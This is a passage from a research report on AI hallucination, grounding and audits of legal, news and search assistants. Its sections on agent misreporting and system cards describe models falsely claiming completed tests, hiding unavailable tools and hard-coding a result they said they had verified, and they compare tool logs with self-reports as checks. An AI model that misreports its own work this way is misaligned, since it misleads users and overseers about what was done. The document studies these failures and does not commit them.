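Agents can also misreport what their tools have just shown them. Zhu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *Phantom Merge*, studied agents that look at several items, choose one, and tell the user something about it that its own record does not support. Suppose an agent recommends a jacket to someone who asked for a waterproof one. Zhu and colleagues distinguish these errors:

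- Misattribution: the agent calls the jacket waterproof because the record of another jacket says so.
- Projection: the agent calls the jacket waterproof because the user asked for that, although its record does not mention it.
- Fabrication: the record gives the colour as blue, and the agent says green without taking this from another item or from the request.

They ran four open models on simulated shopping tasks and on customer-service tasks for a retailer, an airline and a telecom company. People labelled the 2,000 shopping runs by comparing each claim about the chosen item with the records the agent had seen. An OpenAI model labelled the customer-service runs, 1,000 per field, and people checked a sample. The table gives the share of runs with at least one such error.

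| Model | Retail | Airline | Telecom | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 16.5% | 34.0% | 11.7% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.4% | 4.5% | 0.6% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.5% | 5.1% | 27.4% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.1% | 18.6% | 54.1% | 46.8% |

The shopping rates are not typical, because Zhu and colleagues selected runs that involved several items. The models were also weak at the customer-service tasks. Qwen, for example, completed only 4.1% of the telecom tasks correctly, so we can infer little about a leading agent from its rate of 54.1%.

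In shopping, all four models misdescribed the chosen item slightly more often when they had completed the task correctly than they did overall (55.6% versus 46.8% for Qwen). A test that checks only whether the agent picked a suitable product would miss these errors.

In shopping, 63% to 96% of the false claims were projections, in which the agent presented the user's own requirement as a fact about the product. Users find such claims hard to doubt because they confirm what the users hoped to find.

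Zhu and colleagues attribute the errors to the final step, when the model writes its answer from evidence about several items and attaches facts to the wrong ones. They support this indirectly, with a simple classifier trained on Qwen's internal activity just before it wrote each value. In 88.8% of pairs of one false and one correct claim, the classifier gave the false claim the higher risk score. A second signal from the same activity raised this to 96.2%. The model's internal state therefore contains information that could warn of the error, but this does not establish what causes the error or show that the model would admit it if asked.

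### Claims of unfinished work and invented results

Developers now test whether models describe their own work truthfully, and they publish the results in the system cards for new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that counts false claims models make during coding tasks about completed actions, access to tools, checks, or work still running in the background. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made such claims four times as often as its successor, GPT-6 Astra. In another test, the models received a task that would normally need a search, but the search tool was unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as likely as Astra not to mention that the tool was unavailable.

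These ratios show improvement from one model to the other, not how often either misleads people in ordinary use. OpenAI chose the coding tasks because they were likely to provoke dishonesty, and it ran both tests without the standard instructions that discourage it in its products.

In its earlier report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran a simulation based on real ChatGPT conversations, which is closer to ordinary use. The company estimated that Sol would misrepresent whether it had finished its work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI compared many kinds of behaviour without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so some of the differences it found could be due to chance.

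Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists similar false claims. In one case, the model reported that it had tested its work from end to end when it had not. In another, it concluded from a test it had not run that it had found a security problem.

The largest reported improvements come from secondary accounts of Anthropic's tests. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of the company's results for Claude Mythos Preview, earlier models often wrote out a tool call and its result when no tool had run. When a request called for abilities the model lacked, Claude Opus 4.6 avoided inventing anything 26.0% of the time, compared with 84.8% for Mythos Preview. Digital Applied (2026), an agency's blog, gives the rate of dishonest summaries of coding work as 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.6% for Claude Fable 5.

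Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Claude Mythos 5.1, reports that the model was less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it had completed a task. But it was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to say something it knew to be false when it judged the harm to be low. A model can therefore report its own work more truthfully and still become less honest in the situations that MASK tests.

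### Comparing the report with a log

A tool log is a record of each tool call and its result, kept by the software around the model. It doesn't depend on the model's honesty, as long as the model can't edit it. A log is most useful when a model claims an action that never took place. If the model says it ran the tests but the log contains no test run, the claim is false, and software can detect this without judging the quality of the work.

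A log is less decisive when the action took place but did not do what the model claims. OpenAI describes a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol edited an internal research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew that it had not. When someone challenged the claim, the model found that its script just assigned the expected value to the result. A log would show that the script ran without error and returned the right number, so someone would have to read the code to catch the false claim.

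All of the false claims that Zhu and colleagues found in the telecom runs of Qwen and Llama matched the record of an item other than the one the agent chose. A checker that only searched the log for each claim would have accepted every one of them. To catch these errors, a checker has to compare each claim with the record of the chosen item.

Even then, automatic checks miss many false claims. Zhu and colleagues tested several checks on 274 shopping claims, 156 of them false. A language model that checked claims against the chosen item's evidence caught 59.0% of the false ones, and 83.6% of the claims it flagged were false. A stricter method, which dropped claims it could not support with a citation, caught 78.8% with about the same precision.

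Zhu and colleagues' method uses risk scores from the model's internal activity to select claims, then corrects them from the chosen item's record or deletes them. It reduced the share of shopping runs with an error from 51.4% to 6.2%, and the corrected answers contained about 81% as many claims as the originals. Apart from some manual checks, the researchers measured the remaining errors with the same scoring procedure, so the 6.2% may exclude errors that the procedure can't detect.

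Self-reports can cover some failures that leave no trace in a log. The table compares what each could be expected to catch.

| Failure | Tool log | Self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Claims a search or test that never ran | Catches it reliably | Catches it if the model is honest |
| Hides that a tool was unavailable or failed | Catches it if the log records the error | Catches it if the model is honest |
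| Runs a program that does not compute the claimed result | Catches it only if someone reads the code | Catches it if the model is honest and understands its code |
| Gives the chosen item another item's properties | Catches it if the check is specific to the item | May miss it, because the model may not have noticed |
| Breaks an instruction without using a tool | Contains nothing relevant | Often catches it after confession training |
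| Repeats a false statement from a web page | Shows the source but not that it is wrong | Usually misses it |

Even when grounding does not make an answer more accurate, it makes some false self-reports easier to catch because it leaves tool calls to inspect, which a model answering from its weights alone does not. The log and the model's honesty are not enough to catch the error from the false web page in the last row, so someone has to compare the claim with an independent source.

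## Audits of deployed assistants and search products

Academics, journalists and fact-checkers audit assistants and search products by asking them questions as a customer would and grading the answers. These audits cover parts of the system that a laboratory test of a bare model leaves out, such as the search index and the company's instructions to the model. But outsiders can rarely switch search off to compare answers with and without it, so audits are better evidence of how often grounded products are wrong than of how much grounding helps.

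### Legal research tools

Legal publishers made some of the strongest claims for grounding. An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said that RAG reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero", and LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three products from the two companies between March and May 2024.

The researchers publicly registered 202 questions before the test, so that they could not pick the ones the products failed. Of these, 80 were general research questions, including some from a bar exam course, and 70 had answers that depended on the court or the date. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers graded every answer by hand. Another grader, using only the written criteria, agreed with 85.4% of the verdicts in a sample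 of 48.

An answer counted as hallucinated if it stated something false or cited a source that did not support it. It counted as incomplete if the product declined to answer or gave no source for its main claims, and as accurate if it was correct and properly sourced. The last two columns give the share of each product's hallucinated answers that involved poor retrieval and the share that involved a reasoning error, and an answer could involve both.

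| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Poor retrieval | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 47% | 28% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 20% | 61% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | at least 17% | 34% | 49% |

For comparison, the researchers ran GPT-4 without documents. It hallucinated in 43% of its answers, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Lexis+ AI's rate was therefore 60% lower, but Westlaw's was only 23% lower.

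Ask Practical Law AI had about the same error rate as Lexis+ AI but gave less than a third as many accurate answers. It searches only articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, and it often declined to answer. When Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw responded, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to include at least one error.

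Lexis+ AI's most common error was failing to find the right source, while Westlaw more often misread a relevant one. In one answer, Westlaw cited a Supreme Court case for the opposite of what the court had decided. Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with a standard that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It took the standard from a case that described the old law, so the citation was "hallucination-free" only in the sense that the case existed.

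GPT-4 is an imperfect control. The researchers told it to avoid hedging and to cite case law, which it had to do from memory, so some of its hallucinations were probably bad citations rather than false statements of law. The commercial tools had their own hidden instructions and may have used different models. The comparison suggests that grounding helped, but it can't show how much of the difference came from the retrieved documents.

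The results are also old, and LLRX (2026) advises caution because the products tested appear to be older versions. In a more recent test, on HalluHard's legal questions, search reduced hallucinations for one 2025 model but not for another.

In October 2025, the benchmarking company Vals AI compared three newer legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, with ChatGPT and with lawyers doing the research themselves. Leading US law firms helped develop the 200 questions. *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (Scott, 2025) reports that graders assessed whether each answer was accurate, authoritative and appropriate, and that lawyers still did better on issues that needed more nuance.

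LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the four AI products scored within four points of one another, so a specialist legal product had little advantage over a general assistant on these questions. Grounding may still have mattered, because ChatGPT can search the web too. The market leaders were absent, according to the trade article *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*, so the test can't show whether the products that Magesh and colleagues examined have improved.

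### News

In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether eight AI search tools could identify a news article from an excerpt (*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, Columbia Journalism Review). Researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and asked every tool for the headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

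When the tools could not answer accurately, they generally guessed instead of declining. They invented links or cited copies of the article on other sites. Paid versions gave more answers that were confident but wrong than free versions did. A licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company did not guarantee a correct citation. Some publishers blocked the companies' crawlers, so a tool may not have had access to an article, but in that case it should have reported that it could not find the article.

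These results are out of date, since the tools included Grok-2 and other versions that their makers have long since replaced. The task also measures whether a tool can trace a text to its source, not whether it describes the news correctly.

For the EBU's 2025 study, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to ordinary news questions in 14 languages. 45% of responses had at least one significant problem with sourcing, accuracy or something else, according to beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content*. Gemini's rate was 76%, mainly because of poor sourcing. If each assistant gave about a quarter of the responses, the other three averaged about 35%.

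In a press release, the EBU (2025) called the problem systemic and not tied to a particular assistant. All four assistants had the problem, but one had it at more than twice the rate of the others, so the choice of product matters. It also matters which fault a reader cares about, because an answer with a missing or unsuitable source counts towards the 45% even if it is true.

The assistants had improved since the BBC's first study, published in February 2025. The share of the BBC's responses with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, according to Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*. The EBU said it was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis, but it does not appear to have published a 2026 round.

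### Civic facts

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began a more continuous test in 2026. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. The staff scored the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance and not amplifying misinformation.

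Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation associated with the more sensitive questions. Most errors concerned when or where a statement applies. Some chatbots presented outdated figures as current or did not account for a policy change, and several gave the rules of one part of the UK as if they applied in all four nations.

As in the laboratory tests with out-of-scope passages, such an answer may accurately repeat an official page that is from last year or from another country's government. Someone who relied on it might apply for a benefit that doesn't exist where they live.

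Full Fact also found that chatbots sometimes answered inconsistently, and in one case a model abandoned a coherent answer. An audit with only one trial per question would record such a chatbot as right or wrong depending on when it was tested.

The chatbots did worse on new rumours. In an August 28 analysis, Full Fact (2026) asked them about fake content and false claims then circulating online. Several models gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact published its own articles on the claims. A search may have found little before publication, but afterwards a correction was online, so the models either did not find it or did not use it.

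The two results are compatible. Reliable sources have discussed voter identification for years, and models have probably learned much of that material in training. An assistant assessing a fake image from last week depends almost entirely on what its search returns.

### Repeating falsehoods from the web

NewsGuard tests chatbots on false claims in the news. It sells reliability ratings of news sources, so it has a commercial interest in showing that AI products rely on bad ones. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of questions they did not answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard attributes this to web search, which let chatbots answer questions they would previously have declined.

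The chatbots also gave more correct answers. NewsGuard classifies every response as a repeated falsehood, a non-response or a debunk, in which the chatbot refutes the claim. By subtraction, debunks rose from 51% to 65% of responses, while false answers rose by 17 percentage points. Among answered questions, the share of false answers rose from 26% to 35%, so the drop in non-responses doesn't explain the whole increase.

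The monthly results suggest another cause. In June 2025, NewsGuard (2025) counted 94 false answers, 38 non-responses and 198 debunks among 330 responses from 11 chatbots. The results in NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) were much better.

| NewsGuard audit | Repeated the falsehood | Did not answer | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
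| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

In NewsGuard's audits, the rate at which chatbots repeated false claims rose by 15 points between July and August 2025, almost as much as over the whole year from August 2024. The products can't have changed that much in a month. NewsGuard chooses new claims for each audit, and some are harder to check than others. Averaging over ten chatbots doesn't remove this variation, because they are all asked about the same claims. A comparison of August 2024 with July 2025 would have shown a rise of only two points.

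Rates for single products are even less certain. AdNews' *AI false information rate nearly doubles* (2025) lists false information rates of 56.67% for Inflection's Pi, 46.67% for Perplexity, 16.67% for Gemini and 10% for Claude. These percentages are consistent with 30 questions per chatbot. If so, Claude's 10% represents three false answers, and its true rate could be from about 2% to 27%.

Perplexity's result also fits poorly with NewsGuard's explanation. Its rate rose from zero in August 2024 to 46%, and Euronews (2025) notes that the audit does not explain why. Perplexity has been a search product from the start, so it can't have become worse by gaining web search.

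A year later, the US broadcaster NPR ran a test with NewsGuard and reached a more favourable conclusion. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them had spread since December 2025. For each narrative, the team wrote a neutral question about whether the event had happened and a leading question that assumed it had. One leading question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

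In mid-July 2026, NewsGuard put the 30 questions to six chatbots with internet access: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. NPR collected results from four search engines and the AI summaries that three of them showed above the links. NPR then graded the responses against NewsGuard's fact-checks. To count as a debunk, a response had to challenge the claim at the beginning, analyse it or its sources accurately, and reach the right conclusion. NPR called a response muddled if it did only some of these and a complete failure if it did none.

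The chatbots debunked the narratives about three quarters of the time. The summaries did so less often, but still more than half the time. Google's summaries usually debunked the narratives, while Bing's usually did not. However, Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result is based on fewer than 15 answers.

NPR counted only complete failures when it compared chatbots and AI summaries with search engines. A search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, and AI summaries failed more often.

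This standard favors search engines, because one sound link is enough even if the user never opens it. The chatbots' lead is therefore more impressive, and the summaries' worse result may partly reflect the standard. But excluding muddled answers improves the chatbots' results. Meta AI, for example, repeated a false story that Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

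### Why the two tests seem to disagree

The chatbots NPR tested debunked about 75% of the claims, compared with 65% in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit and 75% in its July 2025 audit. The headlines make these results seem further apart than they are because NewsGuard emphasized the falsehoods that chatbots repeated, while NPR emphasized the ones they rejected.

Better models may account for some of the remaining difference, but the tests differed in other ways that could have the same effect:

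- NewsGuard's monthly audits use claims from that month. Some of NPR's were up to seven months old, so fact-checkers had had more time to publish corrections.
- NPR did not test Pi or Perplexity, which had the highest rates of repeated falsehoods in 2025, but it did test Claude and Gemini, which had the lowest.
- NPR tested only foreign propaganda, which fact-checkers monitor closely. NewsGuard's June 2025 audit also covered subjects such as a US budget bill.

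The accuracy of these tools probably depends heavily on the sources available online. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher interviewed by NPR, found in a working paper that AI tools give false information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a syndicated New York Times article, describes an extreme case. The BBC podcaster Thomas Germain published a blog post about a fictional hot-dog-eating championship for journalists and ranked himself first. A day later, Google's summary repeated the ranking as fact.

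Chatbots may have done better than links because of how they used the pages. One ChatGPT answer, for example, included a note that the reported number of signatures on a petition in Taiwan seemed to come from Chinese state media. Differences in retrieval do not seem to explain the gap, since NPR found that AI answers and ordinary search results pointed to state-controlled or state-aligned media at similar rates. But Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in the answers where it failed than in those where it succeeded, so bad sources may still have contributed to its failures.

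NPR did not establish why the summaries did worse. They may have done worse because they are short and rarely include doubts about a source, or because search engines have to produce them quickly, which may leave less time to look for a page that contradicts the rumour.

### Are search summaries correct, and do their sources support them?

Three 2026 audits examined AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's Gemini model writes above search results. Two of them scored correctness and support separately.

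Oumi, a company that builds AI models, audited Google's AI search summaries at the request of The New York Times. It searched Google for the SimpleQA questions in October 2025, when the summaries used Gemini 2, and again in February 2026, after Google had switched them to Gemini 3. Oumi used GPT-5 to judge whether each summary answered the question correctly, and its own model to judge whether the cited text supported each claim.

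*Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that about 91% of 1,609 summaries from the later round were correct, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. Another 52% gave the right answer along with at least one unsupported claim.

The New York Times gives examples of Google summaries that were wrong even though their sources contained the correct information. One summary said the Bob Marley Museum opened in 1987, but it opened in 1986. A Wikipedia page among its sources gave both years, so the wrong answer had some support. Another summary linked to the correct list of members of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, which included the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, but said there was no record of his induction.

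Oumi also compared the two versions of Gemini on 158 questions. Wrong answers fell from 11% to 6% of all answers, while correct answers with an unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%. Among correct answers alone, the share with an unsupported claim rose from 42% to 60%. The newer summaries were more often right but harder to verify from their links. The fall in wrong answers amounts to only about eight questions, so the rise in unsupported claims is the stronger finding.

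Oumi's method may overstate how often support was missing, because its judge received only the linked passages and would fail a claim supported elsewhere on the same page. Oumi also checked its judge by hand on just 25 correct summaries, and it sells the technology used to build such judges. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not represent what people search for.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, used more typical searches. Between March 13 and April 21, 2026, they entered 55,393 trending queries, and Google returned a summary for 7,583 of them. Software split the summaries into 98,020 claims and compared each with the full text of all the cited pages. It classified 89.0% of the claims as supported, 7.0% as absent from the sources, 2.7% as contradicted by a cited page, and 1.4% as claims on which the sources disagreed.

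The researchers could not read social media pages, and some weather pages had changed by the time they collected them. If the social media pages did support every claim counted as unsupported in the summaries that cited them, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. Support was largely unrelated to the credibility of the sources, so citing more credible websites would not necessarily make the summaries more faithful to their sources.

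Xu and colleagues measured only groundedness and did not check whether the claims were true.

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, examined both questions for health. From September 16 to 18, 2026, they submitted 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations for which physicians wrote grading criteria. GPT-4.1 scored the summaries against those criteria, and a public version of Oumi's judge checked the citations.

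The judge found support for 47.1% of the cited statements. It was stricter than people, so the researchers adjusted for this and estimated 56.7%, with a range of 45.3% to 68.6%. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims without a citation.

| Audit of AI Overviews | Questions | Claims supported by their sources | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb, February 2026 | Short factual questions | 67% | 91% of summaries |
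| Xu and colleagues, March–April 2026 | Trending searches | 89% | Not tested |
| Agnoli and colleagues, September 2026 | Health questions | 57% of cited statements | 54% of accuracy points |

Support rates differ partly because the audits used different methods. Xu and colleagues accepted a claim if any cited page supported it, even in vaguer terms, and found support for 94.8% of health claims. Agnoli and colleagues found far less support for health claims in the same Google product. They used much longer and more clinical questions, and Xu and colleagues had only 74 health summaries, but the gap is too large to treat either result as Google's general rate for health.

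Omitted information accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that the summaries lost, so the 54% for correctness doesn't mean that 46% of the medical content was false. On a general check, 93.4% of the summaries contained nothing factually incorrect. But where physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the summaries made such a claim, including some that had passed the general check.

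Agnoli and colleagues found no correlation across summaries between the share of supported statements and the score for accuracy and completeness (0.01, where 1 is perfect). Summaries without citations scored about as well as those with them, 40.4% against 39.2%. The researchers suggest that Gemini may answer mainly from its weights, or may write the answer first and then look for matching sources. If so, the citations would add little to accuracy.

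A simpler explanation is that the two scores measure different things. A summary loses most of its points for omissions, while citations are scored only on the statements it includes. The judge's errors would also weaken any real correlation, since its labels differed from people's on 19 of 100 statements. Among shorter questions, the correlation was slightly positive, at 0.06.

In Oumi's data, the sources supported about 68% of the claims in correct summaries but only about half of those in incorrect ones. Support is therefore some evidence that a short factual answer is right, though some false answers are also supported and many true ones are not.

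### What the audits can't separate

Agnoli and colleagues acknowledge that they would need to run Gemini on the same questions without retrieval to decide between their explanations. Only Magesh and colleagues included an ungrounded model, and it was not the same system with the search removed.

The New York Times article allows a rough comparison between Google's search summaries and the model alone. In Google's tests, Gemini 3 alone gave incorrect information 28% of the time, compared with 9% for the summaries in Oumi's audit. This would be a reduction of about two thirds, in line with the large gains from search on short factual questions. But the two figures come from different testers, and Google may configure the model differently for its search page.

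The error rate also depends on how auditors choose their questions. Magesh and colleagues deliberately wrote difficult questions, because lawyers most need research tools for difficult points and because the companies had claimed to have solved hallucination. They warn that their rates are not estimates for all legal queries. Google objected that NPR's questions were rare. A test using difficult or rare questions can still disprove a claim that a product never hallucinates. Trending searches are closer to everyday use, though they overrepresent sport and entertainment.

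Products also change while people are testing them. Magesh and colleagues noticed that answers from Lexis+ AI changed during their study, and Google's summary can differ between two identical searches made seconds apart. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing no longer showed an AI summary for them. That removes those errors but doesn't show that Bing would handle a new rumour any better.

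## Whether grounding limits the harm of the errors that remain

A link under an answer can limit harm by helping a reader catch a false claim, which would lower the second factor in the harm identity, the chance that an error goes uncaught. This happens only if the answer shows a source for the claim and the reader opens it and notices that it does not support the claim.

### A citation can reassure without being read

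In Google's health summaries, about a fifth of all statements were factual claims without a citation, so readers had no cited source to check. When there is a citation, it may reassure readers who never open it.

Li and Aral (2025) tested this in *Human Trust in AI Search* with a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Participants read answers taken from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and adult vaccines. Some saw the answers without references, and others saw them with references that were either valid or invented, broken or otherwise faulty. Participants then rated how much they trusted each answer and said whether they would share it with a friend.

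References raised both trust and willingness to share, and faulty references raised them as much as valid ones. The effect was larger among people without a college degree. It also varied by subject and was significant only for the questions on inflation, police oversight and jobs replaced by AI, three of the nine asked.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, similarly found that citations raised trust in a commercial chatbot's answers, even when the citations were random. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less, though some may have checked because they were already suspicious.

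Neither experiment shows that links make people believe more falsehoods. Li and Aral varied the references but not the answers, so a participant who trusted a correct summary with a broken link was not wrong about the facts. They also measured trust, not decisions. But if an invented reference raises people's trust as much as a real one, many of them can't be checking the references.

By contrast, trust fell when Li and Aral showed the model's uncertainty by colouring low-confidence passages orange. It fell less when they also coloured high-confidence passages green. Participants who saw the colours spent less time on the answers, so the colours may have discouraged them from reading instead of making them read more carefully.

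### How often people open the source

Pew Research Center (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults who had agreed to share it. In March 2025, 58% of them made at least one Google search that produced an AI summary. They clicked a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits, according to Slashdot's *Google Users Are Less Likely To Click on Links*. They clicked ordinary result links in 8% of visits when there was a summary, compared with 15% when there wasn't.

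People report clicking much more than this. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, 42% of those who use chatbots for news said they always or often click through to the original sources, according to Press Gazette. iMEdD Lab cites a figure of 4% from the same report, but as a share of all respondents in 27 markets. The two figures are consistent if about a tenth of respondents use chatbots for news.

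The 1% is a share of visits to a search page and the 42% is a share of people who use chatbots, so they are not directly comparable. Browsing records are better evidence of what people do, because they don't rely on people remembering or admitting it. But they may understate how often people check when it matters, because Pew's figure covers searches of every kind, including those where people have little reason to open a source, such as looking up the length of a film.

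### How often people notice the mismatch

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied whether people clicked on links to sources and what they did afterwards. In August 2024, 308 US adults each answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Each question had two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. The researchers had prepared Theta's responses using ChatGPT and Perplexity, and half were wrong. Each response came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. All the links led to real and relevant pages, which tended to be accurate.

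The table gives the share of cases in which participants submitted the same answer as Theta.

| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often whether it was right or wrong. Links helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. Without an explanation, links lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10 points and raised agreement with right ones by 6. But assistants usually give an explanation as well as links, and when participants saw both, they still accepted more than three quarters of the errors.

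Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source link, and 45 opened at least one for each of the four questions that had links. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time. Those who had links but did not open them were right 24.2% of the time, and those without links 19.5%. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this difference may be because those who did were already more likely to answer correctly.

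Even after opening a relevant page, participants accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time. The page may have lacked the answer, or they may have missed the passage that contained it. When Theta gave a wrong answer with links, participants opened a link 25% of the time, so they both opened a source and avoided the error only about 9% of the time.

Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves, so the error was visible without a click. For example, when asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, Theta answered yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes about half. Participants accepted these self-contradictory answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent.

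Links also made people more confident in their final answers. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, average confidence was 4.92 out of 7 without links and 5.43 with them. Part of that increase is justified because more participants rejected the wrong answer when they had links, but most still didn't reject it.

These rates probably overstate how many errors people accept on familiar subjects. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so participants had little knowledge to fall back on. Checking also depends on the setting. In a separate study by the same researchers, in which 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, the click rate was 63.8%, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment. On the other hand, Theta was wrong half the time, and people may check an assistant less if it is nearly always right.

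### Errors that lawyers and prosecutors missed

Lawyers have more reason to check than paid volunteers, and they know how to read a cited case, but court records show that some don't check. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains a database of court decisions involving AI-invented material. It had 2,334 entries by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that an entry is normally a decision in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated content. A few entries concern alleged AI use that nobody confirmed.

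The entries seldom identify the tool. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 US entries in the database on October 12. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of them and lawyers for 587. Only 117 of the lawyers' entries name a tool. About 57 mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, 14 mention Claude, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel or Lexis. So grounded products have contributed to the problem. But we can't tell from these counts whether they are safer than general chatbots, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with each, or whether the chatbots had searched the web.

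Penalties vary widely. Of the 587 entries for lawyers, Vaquill counted 116 with a professional sanction and 158 with a sum of money. The median sum was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204, but these sums include legal fee awards as well as fines.

In one English case, a simple search for the cited decision would have exposed the error. Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, reports that a senior prosecutor relied on a nonexistent 2024 decision, *R v J*, when deciding to continue prosecuting a child. The court did not explain how the citation got into the record, but Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) relays the Guardian's understanding that it came from an AI response during an internet search.

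The prosecutor's written record cited *R v J* three times. A more senior prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later, and the error was discovered only after the child's lawyers received the record, more than five months after that. The judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the mistake did not affect the outcome.

Searching for the cited cases would not have exposed the errors in the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), because the cases were real. A court-appointed lawyer had a staff member use Westlaw's CoCounsel to draft an appeal against a sentence increase for a leading role in drug trafficking. The lawyer then worked on the draft for six hours. The filed briefs contained three quotations that do not appear in the cited sources. They also stated that the court had reversed such an increase in an earlier case, *Washington*, when it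 had upheld one. Another cited case, *Anthony*, was decided on a separate question about how to count participants.

The judges noticed, but catching the error at that stage did not make it harmless. The lawyer lost the fee for the appeal and was removed from the case, and the client had to wait for a new lawyer to file new briefs. In a January ruling quoted in Citizen Digital's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs*, the New York judge Linda Kevins warned that such blunders also waste the time and money of the opposing party and the court.

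Different citation errors call for different checks. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, writes for the Free Law Project, a non-profit whose free lookup tool can flag nonexistent cases by comparing citations with more than 18 million in its collection. Hicks recommends reading the decision carefully to catch a real case that does not support the point. Detecting a case that a later court has overturned calls for a citator, a service that tracks how courts have treated earlier decisions.

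Lawyers may not read the cited cases even after someone points out a mistake. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that the quotations in a filing did not exist. The lawyer removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The lawyer chaired the AI subcommittee of a firm that had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

### Why the database can't give an error rate

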